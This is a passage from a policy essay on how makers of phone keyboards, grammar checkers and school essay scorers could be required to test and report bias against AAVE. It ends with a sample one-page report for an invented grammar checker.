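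The objection is stronger against a legal limit than against required publication. A maker close to the limit has a strong reason to remove flags of every kind, including useful ones, while a maker that only has to publish can explain why it kept a flag that many writers want.

### Three possible rules

Legislators or buyers could turn these arguments into a rule in at least three ways. They could require a full report by dialect for every writing tool. They could scale the report to how much the tool intrudes and what its output affects. Or they could require only that makers disclose the reference standard.

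| Tool | Full report for every tool | Scaled report | Reference standard only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone keyboard | All error rates by dialect | Wrong automatic replacements by dialect, including changes of meaning | A statement of which variety its corrections follow |
| Office grammar checker | All error rates by dialect | The reference standard and an internal test, with published results for any feature that rewrites text | A statement that its grammar flags follow standard English |
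| School essay scorer | All error rates by dialect | Score gaps on paired essays, outside testing and a limit set by the school district | A statement of which marks depend on standard English |

#### A phone keyboard

A full report would cover everything the keyboard does, including next-word suggestions that people can easily ignore. The scaled rule focuses on automatic replacements, because these can stay in a message without the writer noticing. The test would need a newly installed keyboard, since many keyboards learn their owner's vocabulary. The maker could also report whether the keyboard stops "correcting" a word like "finna" after the user changes it back twice.

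Disclosure alone, such as a sentence in the settings menu, would achieve little. People who write AAVE on their phones already know that autocorrect wasn't designed around it, and they need it to make fewer bad replacements.

#### An office grammar checker

Disclosure is more useful for a grammar checker. A writer who knows that the tool's flags follow standard English can treat a flag on "be working" as information about a dialect instead of a judgment of their education. This disclosure should appear next to the flag, because few people read a product's documentation.

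The statement wouldn't show whether the tool misreads habitual "be" or misses more typos in AAVE. The scaled rule would require the maker to test for both, but the maker could keep the results private if the tool only underlines words. Many office tools now also rewrite paragraphs, and the maker would have to publish results for that feature.

#### A school essay scorer

An essay scorer produces marks instead of flags, so a report designed for grammar checkers doesn't suit it. Evaluators should compare the marks it gives to pairs of essays that differ only in dialect.

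Suppose a scorer gives each essay one mark out of six for ideas and another for grammar. Adding AAVE features to an essay lowers its grammar mark by an average of 1 point and its ideas mark by 0.4. A district that teaches standard English may accept the lower grammar mark, provided pupils know the rule. But the ideas mark shouldn't fall, because the ideas haven't changed. Disclosing the reference standard would explain the lower grammar mark but wouldn't reveal the drop in the ideas mark.

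The case for a limit is strongest here, because the district can say which marks should not depend on dialect. The district should require the whole confidence interval to fall within the limit. In Siedahmed and colleagues' study of maths answers, for example, the average penalty was tiny, but the interval extended to 0.13 points, so the study would have been too imprecise to show that the model met a limit of 0.1 points.

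#### Which rule is best

The scaled rule is the best of the three. A full report for every tool would use up scarce test text and AAVE speakers' time on features that do little harm. Disclosure alone would take almost no effort and could start at once, but a maker could comply without finding out that its tool changes the meaning of people's sentences.

A drawback of the scaled rule is that someone has to decide which category a tool belongs in, and makers will argue for the one with lighter duties. Regulators can reduce these arguments by classifying each feature according to whether it underlines, replaces, rewrites or scores text. A product with several of these features would have a set of duties for each.

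School districts are well placed to start because they can require tests of essay scorers in their next contracts without waiting for a law. A law would be more useful for keyboards and office tools, since most of their users have no comparable buyer to negotiate for them. It could require disclosure from all makers and publication for features that replace or rewrite text. A legal limit on the overall gap should wait until there is an agreed test and at least a few years of published results.

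### A one-page report

A report can be short if it shows how the maker calculated its figures. This sample uses the results calculated earlier for the invented grammar checker. The intervals account for the fact that each writer contributed several sentences.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tool and version | Example Checker 4.2, default settings, tested in November 2026 |
| What it does | Underlines words and suggests replacements; does not change text by itself |
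| Reference standard | Flags follow standard English; the main results below judge each sentence by the writer's own variety |
| Test text | 1,000 sentences per dialect from emails and essays; 40 writers per dialect |
| Labelling | Three AAVE speakers who also know standard English; individual votes available |
| Clean sentences wrongly flagged | Standard English: 40 of 800 (5%); AAVE: 240 of 800 (30%) |
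| Gap | 25 percentage points (95% interval: 19 to 31) |
| Slips found | Standard English: 160 of 200 (80%); AAVE: 150 of 200 (75%) |
| Wrong flags per 100 words | Standard English: 1.7; AAVE: 3.3 |
| Suggestions that change the meaning | AAVE: 18, all involving habitual "be"; standard English: none |
| Feature flagged most often | Absent copula: 112 of 160 sentences (70%) |
| AAVE results judged by standard English | 40 of 300 clean sentences wrongly flagged (13%) |
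| Change since the last version | First test; no earlier figures |
| Planned repair | A setting for each document that keeps the writer's dialect; fuller messages for habitual "be" |
| Who ran the test | The maker's staff; outside researchers can request bulk access |

A parent or office manager might read only the lines on wrong flags and changes of meaning. A researcher would want the number of clean sentences and the access needed to repeat the test. If the next version wrongly flags no AAVE sentences, both kinds of reader should check the line on slips found before concluding that the tool has improved.
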